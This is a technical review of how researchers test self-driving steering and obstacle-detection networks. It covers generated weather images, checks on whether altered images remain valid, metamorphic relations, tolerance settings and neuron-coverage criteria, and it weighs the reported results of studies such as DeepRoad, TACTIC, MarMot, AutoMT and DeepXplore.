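At the 10-degree limit, Autumn had 35 times as many inconsistencies in snow as Rwightman. Autumn had ranked higher in the challenge, so accuracy in sunshine was a poor guide to stability under these images. Zhang and colleagues list two test recordings with 20,826 frames in total. If they used every frame, Autumn was inconsistent on 56% of the snowy ones.

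Autumn's results in rain look suspicious. The count stays at exactly 5,279 even when the limit is four times as wide, which should remove at least a few borderline cases. Either an output stuck at an extreme value or a mistake in the calculation would produce this pattern.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn does badly because it makes no use of earlier images. But they also say that Autumn first computes optical flow, the apparent motion between successive images. UNIT translates each image separately, so a patch of snow can change shape from one image to the next, and Autumn would register the change as motion. Part of Autumn's poor performance may therefore come from flicker that real snow does not have. Nobody has separated the two explanations, and the same doubt applies to any model that works on sequences of images.

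The team had no objective measure of image quality, so they printed sample images for readers to judge. They also warn that a GAN can omit trees or cars when it translates an image.

### Checking whether the camera image is familiar

DeepRoad includes a second tool, which a car could run while driving, that measures how far the current camera image lies from the training images. A standard image-recognition network called VGGNet converts the content and texture of each image into a long list of numbers. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, then reduces the list to three numbers. The tool averages the distances from the current image to the 100 nearest training images. If the average exceeds a threshold, the car can hand over to a human.

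The team tried this on 600 real images of each kind of weather. With a threshold of 2.5, the tool rejected all the rainy images, 85% of the snowy ones and 21% of the sunny ones. A car that rejected one sunny image in five would be hard to use. The tool may also distinguish weather less well than these results suggest. The sunny images came from Udacity's car and the others from YouTube, so the tool could have been responding to differences between cameras as well as weather.

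If such a check worked, the inconsistency counts would have to be interpreted differently, because a car that reliably hands control to the driver in heavy snow does not need to steer well in it.

### TACTIC's search for the worst weather

DeepRoad produces one version of snow for each image. *Testing DNN-based Autonomous Driving Systems under Critical Environmental Conditions* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2021) searches for the version that causes the most driving errors. Its tool, TACTIC, uses a GAN called MUNIT, which splits an image into a content code for the shape of the road and the objects beside it, and a style code for the amount of snow, the light and the clouds. Applying one style code to every seed image gives the whole recording the same weather.

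TACTIC then searches among the style codes:

1. Start with one style code and apply it to the seed images.
2. Run the steering model and score the code by the number of steering errors and by neuron-level coverage.
3. Change the code at random and score the new version.
4. Keep the better of the two and repeat.

The score includes coverage as a substitute for the variety of errors, so that the search does not find the same failure repeatedly. DeepTest's correlations only weakly support using coverage this way. Li and colleagues report that TACTIC found more errors, and more serious ones, than earlier tools on three driving models and five types of environment.

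A style code is a list of unlabelled numbers. The search may find one that causes steering errors, but a person has to look at the images to tell whether the cause is low sun or deep snow. The search also favours broken images, because a style that erases the lane markings causes many steering errors.

Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024), in *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, found images damaged in this way when they ran TACTIC on 220 photographs of European streets. Their network labels every pixel as road, car, building and so on, and they scored it from 0 to 1 by the overlap between the pixels it labelled as car and the true car pixels. The median score was between 0.8 and 0.9 for sun, night and snow at night, but 0.1 for rain and daytime snow. The team could see no cars in the rain and daytime snow images. TACTIC's images may have been worse because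 the street scenes differ from the highways in Udacity's recordings.

The same paper gives TACTIC an overall average of 0.81. That figure cannot include the broken images, because the averages for the five conditions have a mean of about 0.52.

### Realistic images from a simulator

Attaoui and colleagues start from a simulator instead of a photograph. The simulator supplies a map of the scene with every pixel correctly labelled, and a GAN trained on 2,975 labelled photographs of European streets turns the map into a realistic image. Their tool, DESIGNATE, moves and turns the simulated car to find images that the network being tested labels badly and that differ from those already found.

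The search used up to 1,200 images per run. With DESIGNATE, the median overlap for cars was 0.77, compared with 0.84 for the same search on plain simulator images and 0.85 for random car positions with the GAN. Combining the search with the GAN therefore produced harder images than using either alone. The network found no car pixels in a quarter of DESIGNATE's images.

The GAN may have left some of those cars out of its images. To catch missing cars, the tool discards an image if the network does much worse on it than on the simulator's version. But when the network already misses the car in the simulator's version, its performance doesn't drop, so the tool keeps the image even if the GAN left the car out.

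In a second experiment with images of Mars, the GAN made the test easier. The median overlap, averaged over all labels, was 0.49 with the GAN and 0.32 without it. Attaoui and colleagues attribute the low score without the GAN to the crude graphics of their Mars simulator, which confused a network trained on real photographs. A tester who used the simulator's images directly would have mistaken those failures for faults in the network.

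Retraining on DESIGNATE's images raised the network's accuracy by eight percentage points, more than retraining on images from the competing methods did. The network was labelling pixels, so these results give little indication of how much retraining would improve predictions of steering angles.

### Three ways to use a diffusion model

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image remains, usually guided by a written description. Ready-made models can already generate images of deserts and dust storms, so the tester does not have to collect videos of either. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses three of these models to extend the range of conditions in Udacity's simulator.

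*Instruction editing* takes an image and a command such as "change season to autumn", and may alter any pixel. *Inpainting* keeps the road and repaints everything around it, using the simulator's exact outline of the road. *Inpainting with refinement* does the same, then adds noise to the whole image and removes it so that the road and the new surroundings match better. A drawing of the original image's edges guides the refinement.

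An automatic check compared the outline of the road before and after each change and discarded images in which the outline differed too much. The failures in the table are collisions and lane departures over 36 simulated drives per method.

| Method | Time per image | Images that passed | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction editing | 0.9 s | 52% | 411 |
| Inpainting | 1.2 s | over 99% | 97 |
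| Inpainting with refinement | 2.2 s | 88% | 92 |

Diffusion models are too slow for a simulator that draws several images a second, and they may generate a different forest in every frame. Baresi and colleagues therefore used the diffusion models' output to train a small, fast network for each method and condition, a step known as distillation. They used a CycleGAN, a network that learns to translate between two sets of images. It took 12 milliseconds per image and lengthened a test drive from 15.7 minutes to 16.0, while a drive with the diffusion models took between 53 and 77 minutes. Training each network took about four hours of graphics-card time.

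### What the simulated drives found

The team chose nine conditions: sunny, summer, afternoon, autumn, desert, winter, dust storm, forest and night. They left out rain and snow, the two conditions that DeepRoad generates, because a slippery road may call for different steering. They ran each condition with three methods and four lane-keeping models (DAVE-2, Chauffeur, Epoch and a newer design called a vision transformer), for a total of 108 drives, which produced 600 failures.

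Baresi and colleagues describe this as 20 times the number of failures under the simulator's own conditions, which was 31. That ratio compares totals without adjusting for the number of drives. If the simulator's own set had eight conditions, the four models made 32 drives under them and failed about once per drive. They failed 5.6 times per drive under the generated conditions, so the failure rate there would be about six times as high.

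Instruction editing accounts for 411 of the 600 failures. It also had the most rejected images, and human raters found its output the least realistic. The team suggests that the odd-looking images may mislead the models, or that the scenery may be further from anything in the training data. Without instruction editing, 189 failures remain in 72 drives, or 2.6 per drive, which is a more cautious estimate of what the method adds.

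Inpainting leaves the road unchanged, so almost all its images are valid. It can show that a model relies too much on the background, but it does not test how the model handles worn markings, wet asphalt or snow on the lane.

Baresi and colleagues also retrained the four models on a mixture of original and generated images. Failures under the simulator's own conditions fell by 35% on average and by up to 82% in fog. This is stronger evidence than DeepTest's retraining experiment because the generator had not produced the test conditions, although some of the gain may come from the extra training itself.

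The next test used a more complex system called InterFuser in CARLA, a simulator of city traffic. InterFuser uses three cameras and a laser scanner, and it also controls the speed. The generated scenery changed the camera images but not the laser data. In ten scenarios with the original scenery, InterFuser had no collisions and broke no traffic rules. With the generated scenery, it ran 25 red lights and hit three vehicles, but it also had more chances to fail because each scenario was run in several versions. Some of the red-light violations may be due to errors in the generated images. The fast network repaints the whole image, and the check compares the outlines of traffic lights, so a light could keep its shape but lose its colour. Testing with the generated scenery took 20% longer.

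### Diffusion images as a crash warning

Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique (2025), in *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, used altered images to predict crashes. A digital twin is a virtual copy of a system and its surroundings. Their framework takes an image from the Udacity simulator and uses the diffusion model Stable Diffusion XL to change the background, add snow or narrow the lane. If the change alters DAVE-2's steering by more than a set tolerance, the framework reports a likely crash.

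The snow version of the new framework recognised 141 of 196 crashes, while DeepRoad recognised 44. Of the snow version's warnings, 66% were correct, which the paper presents as far better than the 37% of the best older method. But the two percentages come from different mixtures of cases. The new framework was tested on 480 cases without a crash and raised a false warning in 15% of them. The best older method was tested on 2,848 and raised one in 6%. At a rate of 15%, the new framework would raise 427 false warnings in 2,848 such cases, and only about a quarter of its warnings would be correct. It recognises more crashes but also raises false warnings more often.

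### Video and world models

Filters, GANs and diffusion editors start from an image from a camera or simulator, whereas a world model is a neural network that generates the view itself. It takes the recent images and the car's latest action, and predicts the next camera image. Baresi and colleagues give DriveGAN, GAIA-1, DriveDreamer and UniSim as examples. UniSim turns a single recorded drive into a simulation in which the car can take a different path. In 2025, the British company Wayve presented GAIA-2, which generates several camera views at once. In February 2026, the robotaxi operator Waymo announced a world model that produces laser-scanner data as well as video.

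A model that generates a sequence of frames as a whole can keep them consistent, so that a snowdrift stays in place as the car passes it. This is the main reason to use such a model for testing. Consistency matters most when testing driving models that work on sequences, such as Chauffeur and Autumn.

Distillation may provide some of the same benefit. Baresi and colleagues measured how abruptly the steering changed compared with normal conditions. They did not measure flicker, but strong flicker should make the steering jerky. The three convolutional models steered more smoothly than normal in 24 of 27 combinations of method and condition group, while the vision transformer steered more jerkily in all nine of its combinations. The fast networks therefore seem steady enough for the convolutional models, but the transformer's result could reflect flicker or the strange scenery.

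Baresi and colleagues argue that world models are least reliable when the car makes a mistake, because they learn physics from recorded driving, which contains few crashes and few cars leaving the road. Those moments matter most in a test. A generated video also has no known lane centre, so the tester has to estimate the car's position from the picture. For these reasons, Baresi and colleagues kept an ordinary simulator for the physics and replaced only the scenery. They argue for this choice but did not run a world model for comparison.

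*Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reviews 91 studies, most of which use generative models to create or modify traffic scenarios. Common problems include heavy computing requirements and poor results on situations that are rare in the training data. The second problem is serious for testers, who turn to generated images because rare situations are hard to record.

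### Matching the method to the question

| Question | Suitable method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| How much blur, darkness or camera shift changes the steering? | Filters and small geometric changes | Large shifts change the correct angle |
| Down to what visibility does the model steer normally? | Physical fog | Wrong distances, leftover shadows |
| Does snow or rain upset the model on a recorded drive? | GAN translation, as in DeepRoad | Missing objects, flicker, the look of a single video |
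| Which version of the weather is worst? | Search over styles, as in TACTIC | The search finds broken images |
| Does unfamiliar scenery make the car leave its lane? | Inpainting with a distilled network in a simulator | The road surface goes untested |
| How does the model react over several seconds of realistic video? | World model | Unreliable physics after a mistake |

Filters and physical fog are the sensible choice for a first test of a steering model, because the tester knows exactly what has changed. A GAN or diffusion model is worthwhile when the test concerns how the road surface or surroundings look.

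Tests with a generator also need a control, in which the tester passes the seed images through the generator without changing the weather, for example by encoding a sunny image and decoding it as sunny. Any change in the steering then comes from the generator. The closest equivalent in Baresi and colleagues' experiment is the group of sunny, summer and afternoon conditions, which resemble the training images. This group still produced 69 of the 600 failures, and the generator alone may have caused some of them.

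## Telling a steering error from a false alarm

A tool may report a steering error on an altered image even though the model steered correctly. This can happen because the alteration spoiled the image, for example by erasing the road, or because the tester expected the wrong steering. DeepTest found its 130 false alarms by looking at every image, but this is slow when a tool reports thousands of errors, so researchers have tried to automate part of the work.

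### When moving the picture moves the car

A shifted or slanted image shows the road as if the car were in a different position or facing a different direction. Turning the car shifts the whole picture sideways. Moving the car sideways slants the picture, because the near parts of the road shift more than the distant ones and the horizon stays in place. If the road is flat, a tester can calculate the movement that matches each alteration from the camera's height, its field of view and the image width in pixels.

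| Alteration | Equivalent movement | Correct steering |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways shift of 10 pixels | Car turned by 1 degree | Almost the same |
| Sideways shift of 100 pixels | Car turned by 10 degrees | Back towards the road |
| Shear of 0.1, horizon fixed | Car 13 cm to one side | Almost the same |
| Shear of 1.0, horizon fixed | Car 1.3 m to one side | Back towards the lane centre |
| Rotation about the image centre | Camera tilted on its mount | The same |

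At 72 km/h, a car pointing 10 degrees away from the direction of the road drifts about 3.5 metres sideways in a second, roughly the width of a lane. A model that steers back is right, but a rule that requires the original steering angle will count the correction as an error. Tian and colleagues assumed that the steering angle stays the same only for geometric changes "with small parameter values", but DeepTest's settings include both of the large changes in the table.

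Shearing or rotating an image can also shift it, depending on which point stays fixed. DeepTest's shear fixes the top row of the image instead of the horizon. If the horizon lies halfway down the picture, even the mildest shear moves it by 24 pixels, as if the car had turned by 2.5 degrees. The rotation matrix in the DeepTest paper turns the image about its top-left corner, so a 30-degree rotation also moves the centre of the picture 163 pixels to the left. Testers can avoid these shifts by fixing the horizon in a shear and the centre in a rotation. They can also correct the expected steering angle for the equivalent movement of the car.

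### How often generators produce invalid images

A steering model outputs an angle for any image of the right size, even a photograph of a kitchen. Many ordinary programs, by contrast, reject bad input. For example, a square-root function can reject a negative number.

In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) call an input valid if a human expert can confidently give it a label from the system's domain. They treat realism separately, because a crude picture of a dog is still recognisable. They also check separately whether the original label still applies. A steering test needs all three: a recognisable road, conditions that could occur, and a bend that still calls for the expected steering.

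The two researchers ran five test generators on networks that recognise handwritten digits, house numbers and everyday objects. They asked 220 people what the generated images showed, and ran two automatic validators on the same images. One validator, SelfOracle, compresses an image and rebuilds it with a network trained on the classifier's training images. It rejects the image as unfamiliar if the rebuilt copy differs too much from the original.

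Overall, the automatic validators accepted 84% of the images and agreed with people 78% of the time. Both rates varied widely between tools, as these four cases show.

| Images and generator | Accepted by SelfOracle | Accepted by people | Valid images that kept their label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, DeepXplore | 35% | 81% | 92% |
| House numbers, Sinvad | 100% | 90% | 9% |
| House numbers, DeepJanus | 1% | 61% | 9% |
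| Everyday objects, Sinvad | 100% | 60% | 83% |

Sinvad's house-number tests are the clearest example of how realistic images can cause false alarms. The tool started with images of the digit 5 and generated realistic house numbers, but most of them no longer showed a 5. The classifier correctly did not label these as 5s, yet the tool counted each one as a misclassification. A driving test would have the same problem if it turned a road image into a realistic snowy scene where the road bends the other way, because correct steering would be counted as an error.

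SelfOracle rejected many of DeepXplore's digits because their backgrounds were no longer completely black, though this did not bother people. This kind of validator measures how closely an image resembles the training images. If the driving model's training images all show sunshine, the validator may reject a good picture of snow, which is the kind of image the tester wants. The study covered only classifiers, with 20 to 100 images per tool and task, so its percentages do not apply to road images.

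### Checking that the road stayed in place

For lane keeping, a tester can ignore the weather and compare only the road. *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving Testing* (Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2024) introduced a measure that does this, One Class – Targeted Semantic Segmentation (OC-TSS). A segmentation network, which assigns every pixel to a category, marks the road in the original and altered images. OC-TSS then compares only the two road regions.

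The version that Baresi and colleagues use runs from 0 for completely different roads to 1 for identical ones. They discard any image that scores below 0.9. A common measure of overlap, intersection over union, shows how such a score behaves:

overlap = pixels marked as road in both images / pixels marked as road in at least one image

Suppose the road covers 100 pixels of a very small image.

| What the alteration did | Road pixels afterwards | In both | In at least one | Overlap | Decision at 0.9 |
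|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow covered a thin strip at the edge | 94 | 94 | 100 | 0.94 | Keep |
| The road became wider | 115 | 100 | 115 | 0.87 | Discard |
| The road now bends left nearby | 100 | 80 | 120 | 0.67 | Discard |
| A distant bend changed direction | 100 | 96 | 104 | 0.92 | Keep |

An image generator can reverse a distant bend without much reducing the overlap between the road areas in the original and altered images, because distant road takes up few pixels. It can also move or erase a lane marking without reducing the overlap, because markings count as road. Both changes can alter the correct steering. Testers can reduce the first problem by scoring the upper part of the road separately, and the second by giving lane markings their own category.

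Baresi and colleagues chose the 0.9 limit after sorting 150 simulator images by hand into straight roads, left turns and right turns. They wanted a limit that separated the groups and preferred discarding some good images to keeping bad ones. They then showed people 108 pairs of images, half of which had passed the check, and asked whether both images showed the same road. At least two thirds of the participants agreed on 87 pairs.

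| | People: same road | People: different road |
|---|---|---|
| Check kept the image | 48 | 3 |
| Check discarded the image | 16 | 20 |

The paper gives the rate of wrongly accepted images as 3%, or 3 of all 87 pairs. Testers need two other figures: 6% of the 51 images the check kept were invalid, and it accepted 13% of the 23 invalid images. It also discarded a quarter of the valid ones. The real error rates may be higher, because the comparison leaves out the 21 pairs people could not agree on.

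Lambertenghi and Stocco tested whether OC-TSS also predicts how a steering model will react, using 197 matched pairs of real and simulated images from a small model car on an indoor track. Changes in the road region correlated with DAVE-2's additional steering error at 0.31 to 0.44, depending on the image generator. Comparing every category instead of only the road gave correlations of 0.13 to 0.20. Even a correlation of 0.44 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the error, so OC-TSS, though useful for filtering images, is much less useful for predicting failures.

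### Using human eyesight as the limit

No driver could follow the road in an image blurred beyond recognition, so a steering error on such an image means little. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, measured how much an image can be altered before people get worse at recognising cars. About 2,000 participants saw images for a fifth of a second each and answered "car" or "not car". The researchers scored each alteration from 0, for no visible loss of quality, to 1, and looked for the score at which participants' accuracy dropped significantly.

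That limit was 0.98 for blur, 0.84 for frost, 0.77 for contrast and 0.48 for random colour changes. People could cope with far more blur than colour distortion, so a single limit would be too strict for some alterations and too lenient for others.

Hu and colleagues also measured when people's answers began to differ from those given for the unaltered images. When contrast was altered, this happened at 0.28, well below the 0.77 at which accuracy fell. The tester has to decide whether the model should remain correct or merely consistent, because the two requirements lead to different limits.

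These numbers apply to recognising cars in one collection of photographs. For steering, participants would have to say which way the road bends, preferably from a short video, because drivers see a moving scene. The quality score suits blur, noise and changes in brightness, but not shifted images, because a shifted image can be sharp and still call for different steering.

### What should happen to the output

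Once the image is valid, the tester has to state what the model should do with it. Most relations for steering fit the form that Zhang and colleagues use in DeepRoad:

f(T(x)) ≈ g(f(x))

Here x is the seed image, f is the model, T is the alteration and g is the expected effect on the output. For example, g leaves the steering angle unchanged for fog and reverses its sign for a mirrored image. Relations about speed are usually inequalities. If T adds a pedestrian in front of the car, f should output a lower speed than it does for x.

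A test that requires the output to change can expose a model that always drives straight ahead, which the fog relation cannot do. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Deep Learning Models for Image Analysis Using Object-Relevant Metamorphic Relations*, applied both kinds of requirement to image classifiers. Changing the background should leave the answer similar, and removing the object should change it. They judged that more than 5.3% of the correct answers from ten classifiers relied on irrelevant features. An equivalent driving test would paint over the road in an image of a sharp bend. If the model still outputs the same angle, it is probably using the trees or buildings.

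In traffic, more than one response is often acceptable, so a broken relation is not always an error. Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, therefore search for scenes in which one version of a driving system breaks a relation much more severely than another version. This shows what an update has changed and gives less weight to cases in which both versions break a badly chosen relation equally, but also to real faults that both versions share.

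### A mirrored road, worked through

If a road bends left, its mirror image bends right by the same amount. The steering angle should therefore keep its size and change its sign. Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023), in *MarMot*, use this relation in a tool that checks a car while it is driving. For the mirrored image, they measure the violation as

u = |−s − s′|,

where s is the model's angle on the original image and s′ its angle on the mirrored one.

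Suppose the human driver steered −0.20, to the left, and the model outputs −0.18. Under the relation, the model should output 0.18 on the mirrored image, but it outputs 0.06. The difference is 0.12, which exceeds the tolerance of 0.05, so the tool reports an error. If the correct angles are opposites, the two outputs' errors must add up to at least 0.12, so at least one output is wrong by 0.06 or more. Measured against the human angle, which becomes 0.20 when mirrored, the model is off by only 0.02 on the original image but by 0.14 on the mirrored one.

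Mirroring can also reveal a constant bias. On a straight road, a model that always steers 0.05 too far to the right outputs 0.05 in both clear weather and fog, so comparing the two does not reveal the bias. On the mirrored road it again outputs 0.05, but the mirroring relation requires −0.05. The violation is 0.10, twice the bias.

The relation fails when the two sides of the scene differ in a way that matters. Where traffic keeps right, a mirrored two-way road shows the car driving on the left, so a model that steers to the right may be following the traffic rules it learned. In the United States, a yellow line usually separates opposing traffic and a white line marks the right-hand edge, and mirroring swaps them. Mirroring also makes writing unreadable. *Evaluating Human Trajectory Prediction with Metamorphic Testing* (2024) gives the example of the word "Slow" painted on a street, and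 avoids the problem by mirroring a simplified map of the scene instead of the photograph.

Whether mirroring an image should reverse the steering angle also depends on the camera's position. Ayerdi and colleagues assume a front camera in the middle of the car. *Robust Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Vehicles using End-to-End Imitation Learning* (2020) describes training on mirrored images from the centre camera, with the steering angle reversed, but leaves the side cameras' images unmirrored. Mirroring would make the left camera's view look like the right camera's, and the steering correction for the camera's position would then be wrong. A model trained on mirrored images has already been trained to reverse its steering for them, so passing the mirroring test is weaker evidence in its favour.

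MarMot uses the mirrored image and four mild changes, in brightness, contrast, noise and blur, as separate relations. On a small physical car, it detected up to 65% of external problems such as fog, and all the problems caused by badly trained models. In simulation, it detected up to 54% and 88%, respectively. These are the best results across the relations and settings, so a tester cannot attribute them to mirroring alone.

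### Relations taken from traffic rules

Writing relations by hand takes time, and traffic rules differ between countries. Liang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *AUTOMT*, use language models to turn official rules into tests. The tool works in four steps:

1. Three language models each rewrite a traffic rule as a relation with a road type, a change to the scene and an expected response. An example is "at an intersection, add a red light, and the car should slow down".
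2. A further check asks three yes-or-no questions about each version and picks the most consistent one.
3. A model that can interpret images describes a recorded drive, and the tool selects a relation that fits the road, speed and steering.
4. Image generators add the object or change the weather, and a video model turns the result into a short sequence.

Liang and colleagues used AutoMT to translate 38 German and 72 Californian rules into relations. Three experts compared each relation with its rule and agreed, or strongly agreed, that it matched in 93.3% of the German cases and 94.4% of the Californian ones. These figures measure how faithfully AutoMT translates rules, not how often it reports a real driving error.

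Some of the rejected relations ignored the car's current speed. One required the car to slow down at a new 50 km/h sign, even if it was already driving more slowly. Another required it to keep its speed at a green light, which is wrong if the car is standing still. AutoMT tries to avoid such cases in step 3 by checking the recorded speed.

Only 40.74% of the German test cases and 47.90% of the Californian ones passed the automatic validity checks. In most of the failures, the requested change did not appear properly in the image. Test cases from nine relations that experts wrote by hand passed more often in Germany (50.41%) and less often in California (38.80%). The image generator is therefore a bigger obstacle than the translation of the rules.

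Liang and colleagues then showed 118 of the valid cases to 15 licensed drivers, who judged whether the driving model's response was reasonable.

| | Drivers: unreasonable | Drivers: reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| AutoMT reported a violation | 29.3% | 14.8% |
| AutoMT reported none | 19.0% | 36.9% |

AutoMT and the drivers agreed on 66.2% of the cases. They would have agreed on about half by chance, given how often each judged a response to be wrong. By the drivers' standard, a third of AutoMT's reports were false alarms, and it missed 39% of the responses they considered unreasonable. In one missed case, the driving model slowed down for a red light when the drivers expected it to stop. In one false alarm, the model kept its speed in snow, which the drivers considered safe. The drivers often disagreed with each other, so their judgement is also uncertain.

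AutoMT reported more violations than the handwritten relations for all six driving models, for example 27.83% against 16.22% for one model in Germany. Some of this difference may be false alarms, but the study with drivers can't be used to check this because it did not include the handwritten relations.

### Choosing the tolerance

Even a good model changes its steering angle slightly when the image changes, so a test needs a tolerance. Suppose a tester has 1,000 altered images. On 900 of them, the change in angle is harmless, with a mean of 0 degrees and a standard deviation of 2. On the other 100, the model makes a real error, and the change has a mean of 8 degrees and a standard deviation of 3. If the changes in both groups are normally distributed, the tolerance has the following effect.

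| Tolerance | False alarms | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 degrees | 120 | 5 |
| 5 degrees | 11 | 16 |
| 8 degrees | 0 | 50 |

No tolerance value eliminates both false alarms and missed steering errors. A low value makes sense if someone can review the reports quickly, while an unattended test that blocks a software release may need a higher one. Setting λ in DeepTest involves the same choice.

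MarMot sets its threshold in proportion to the largest violation seen in normal driving. It also adds up recent violations, giving older ones less weight. Over three images, the weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. A violation of 0.3 in a single image adds at most 0.3 to the total, but the same violation in three successive images adds up to 0.55. MarMot can therefore raise an alarm for a lasting violation without raising one for a brief jump.

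The reference angle matters as much as the tolerance. DeepRoad uses the model's own output on the original image as its reference. If the human steered straight and the model steers 10 degrees left on both the original and altered images, the difference is zero and DeepRoad reports no error, however low the tolerance. Where human angles exist, testers should compare the model's output on the altered image with both the human angle and the original output, and record which check failed.

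### A relation tested on Baidu's Apollo

The steering models in most of these studies are small research networks, but in 2018 two software-testing researchers applied a metamorphic relation to Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu that ran on real vehicles. They tested the part that finds obstacles in data from a LiDAR, a laser scanner that records the surroundings as a cloud of points.

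Apollo uses a detailed map to remove points outside the drivable area before it looks for obstacles. A few extra points outside that area, such as dust or sensor noise, should therefore never make an obstacle on the road disappear. If O is the set of obstacles found in the original data and O′ the set found after adding points, the relation is

O ⊆ O′.

The researchers took 1,000 recorded scans, most with more than 100,000 points each, and added random points outside the drivable area. They counted a violation whenever Apollo found fewer obstacles than it had in the original scan.

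| Points added | Scans with fewer obstacles |
|---|---|
| 10 | 27 (2.7%) |
| 100 | 121 (12.1%) |
| 1,000 | 335 (33.5%) |

Adding ten points to one scan made the system miss a pedestrian, and adding 1,000 points to another made it miss three cars. Baidu's team confirmed the problem and suggested training the network on similar altered data.

This is stronger evidence of a fault than most steering reports, because the relation follows from Baidu's own description of the software and needs no tolerance. Counting obstacles is also a cautious test, since it misses cases in which one obstacle vanishes and a false one appears. But a lower count could also mean that Apollo had merged two neighbouring cars into one obstacle. The researchers did not test the later stage that tracks obstacles from scan to scan, which might keep track of an obstacle that detection briefly missed. The results show a fault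 in obstacle detection, but not how often a car would have hit something.

### Checklist for reported errors

The order below puts the quick checks first.

1. **Group the reports.** Treat successive images from the same stretch of road as one event, and note how long it lasts.
2. **Check the seed image.** If the model already steers badly on it, record an ordinary error and do not blame the alteration.
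3. **Compare the two images.** Look at the distant road, lane markings, traffic lights and other vehicles as well as the overlap score. Discard the report if a person can't tell where the road goes.
4. **Recalculate the expected angle.** For a shift, shear or rotation, work out the equivalent movement of the car.
5. **Check that the relation fits the scene.** Consider the car's speed, the side of the road it drives on, and any markings or signs that the alteration reversed.
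6. **Vary the strength and the tolerance.** An error that appears at only one fog setting, or just beyond the tolerance, needs more evidence than one that persists.
7. **Ask a second person.** Show them the altered image without the model's output, and ask what a driver should do. Keep disagreements in a separate "undecided" group.
8. **Review some images that passed.** A random sample gives an estimate of the missed errors, which the reports alone cannot provide.

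## Coverage criteria computed from neuron activations

A coverage criterion is used to determine, in part, what a test set has missed. It lists items to exercise and scores the test set by the share it has exercised. For a neural network, the items can be single neurons, ranges of activation or combinations of neurons. The score measures activity inside the network and does not depend on whether the steering was correct.

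The same example illustrates all the criteria below. A layer has three neurons, and the tester has a clear road image and a foggy version of it.

| | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range on the training images | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 |
| Clear image | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Foggy image | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The fog pushes C higher than any training image did. Some criteria register this and others do not.

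### Neuron coverage

DeepTest adopted neuron coverage, which Pei and colleagues introduced in 2017 for their tool DeepXplore. A neuron is covered if its activation exceeds a threshold t for at least one test image, and the score is the share of neurons covered.

(The formula printed in the paper requires the activation to exceed t for every test image, so adding tests could lower the score. The team's experiments use "at least one".)

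With a threshold of 0.5, the clear image activates B and C, so the coverage score is 2/3. The foggy image activates the same two neurons, so the score stays at 2/3. C's value goes beyond its training range, but this doesn't change the score because C was already covered.

The criterion needs only the activations and a threshold, and the computer has to store just one yes or no per neuron. But the threshold has a large effect on the score, and so does scaling. Activations in one layer can be much larger than in another, so where the ranges differ, DeepXplore first rescales each layer's activations for each image:

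scaled activation = (activation − lowest in the layer) / (highest in the layer − lowest in the layer)

For the clear image, A becomes 0, B becomes 1 and C becomes 0.62. For the foggy image, C becomes 0.69.

| Threshold | Clear image, unscaled | Both images, unscaled | Both images, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 2/3 |
| 0.2 | 2/3 | 3/3 | 2/3 |
| 0.5 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 0.75 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

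Coverage for the same two images ranges from 1/3 to 3/3, depending on the threshold and scaling. The foggy image increases coverage in only one case, with a threshold of 0.2 and no scaling.

In *DeepGauge*, Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) object to the scaling because it removes the difference between strong and weak activity. The strongest neuron in a layer always gets a 1, however weakly the layer responds. For example, an almost black image might give activations of 0.001, 0.014 and 0.009, about a hundredth of those for the clear image, but after scaling the values are again 0, 1 and 0.62.

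They also object to using one threshold for all neurons. Some neurons have high activations for almost every image, while the activations of others never rise far above zero. With a threshold of 0.5, the first test covers the high-activation neurons, but there may be no test that covers the low-activation ones.

Ma and colleagues measured neuron coverage in image classifiers at thresholds of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75. Adversarial examples are images with small changes chosen to make the network give a wrong answer. Adding them to the ordinary test images hardly changed neuron coverage at any threshold.

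Pei and colleagues found some evidence that different content activates different neurons. On average, an image activated about 84 of the 268 neurons in a digit classifier. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons, and two images of different digits shared 46. A test set that covers more neurons should therefore tend to include more varied digits. A tester cannot tell from this comparison whether two snowy bends differ in a way that matters for steering.

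### DeepXplore's search for disagreements

DeepXplore uses neuron coverage to generate tests. Its oracle is differential testing, which runs several programs for the same task on one input and reports any disagreement. The tool therefore needs at least two networks but no human labels.

For classifiers, the search starts with a seed image that every network assigns to the same class c. It then changes the image to increase the following sum:

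Σ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ · fₙ(x)

Here x is the image, Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k assigns to class c, and the sum Σ covers every network except network j, which the tool picks at random. The first two terms favor images that network j no longer classifies as c but the other networks still do. The last term, fₙ(x), is the activation of a neuron n that no earlier test has activated. The tester sets λ₁ and λ₂ to balance the terms.

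The search proceeds in small steps:

1. Calculate the gradient, which shows how the sum would respond to a small change in each pixel.
2. Restrict the change to one that could occur in practice, for example the same change in brightness for every pixel.
3. Change the image slightly in that direction and run the networks again.
4. If they now disagree, keep the image as a test and record the neurons it activated. Otherwise repeat.

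The other permitted image changes are a single rectangle that blocks part of the view and several tiny black rectangles that imitate dirt on the lens. A steering model outputs an angle instead of class probabilities, so a disagreement here means that one network steers differently from the others.

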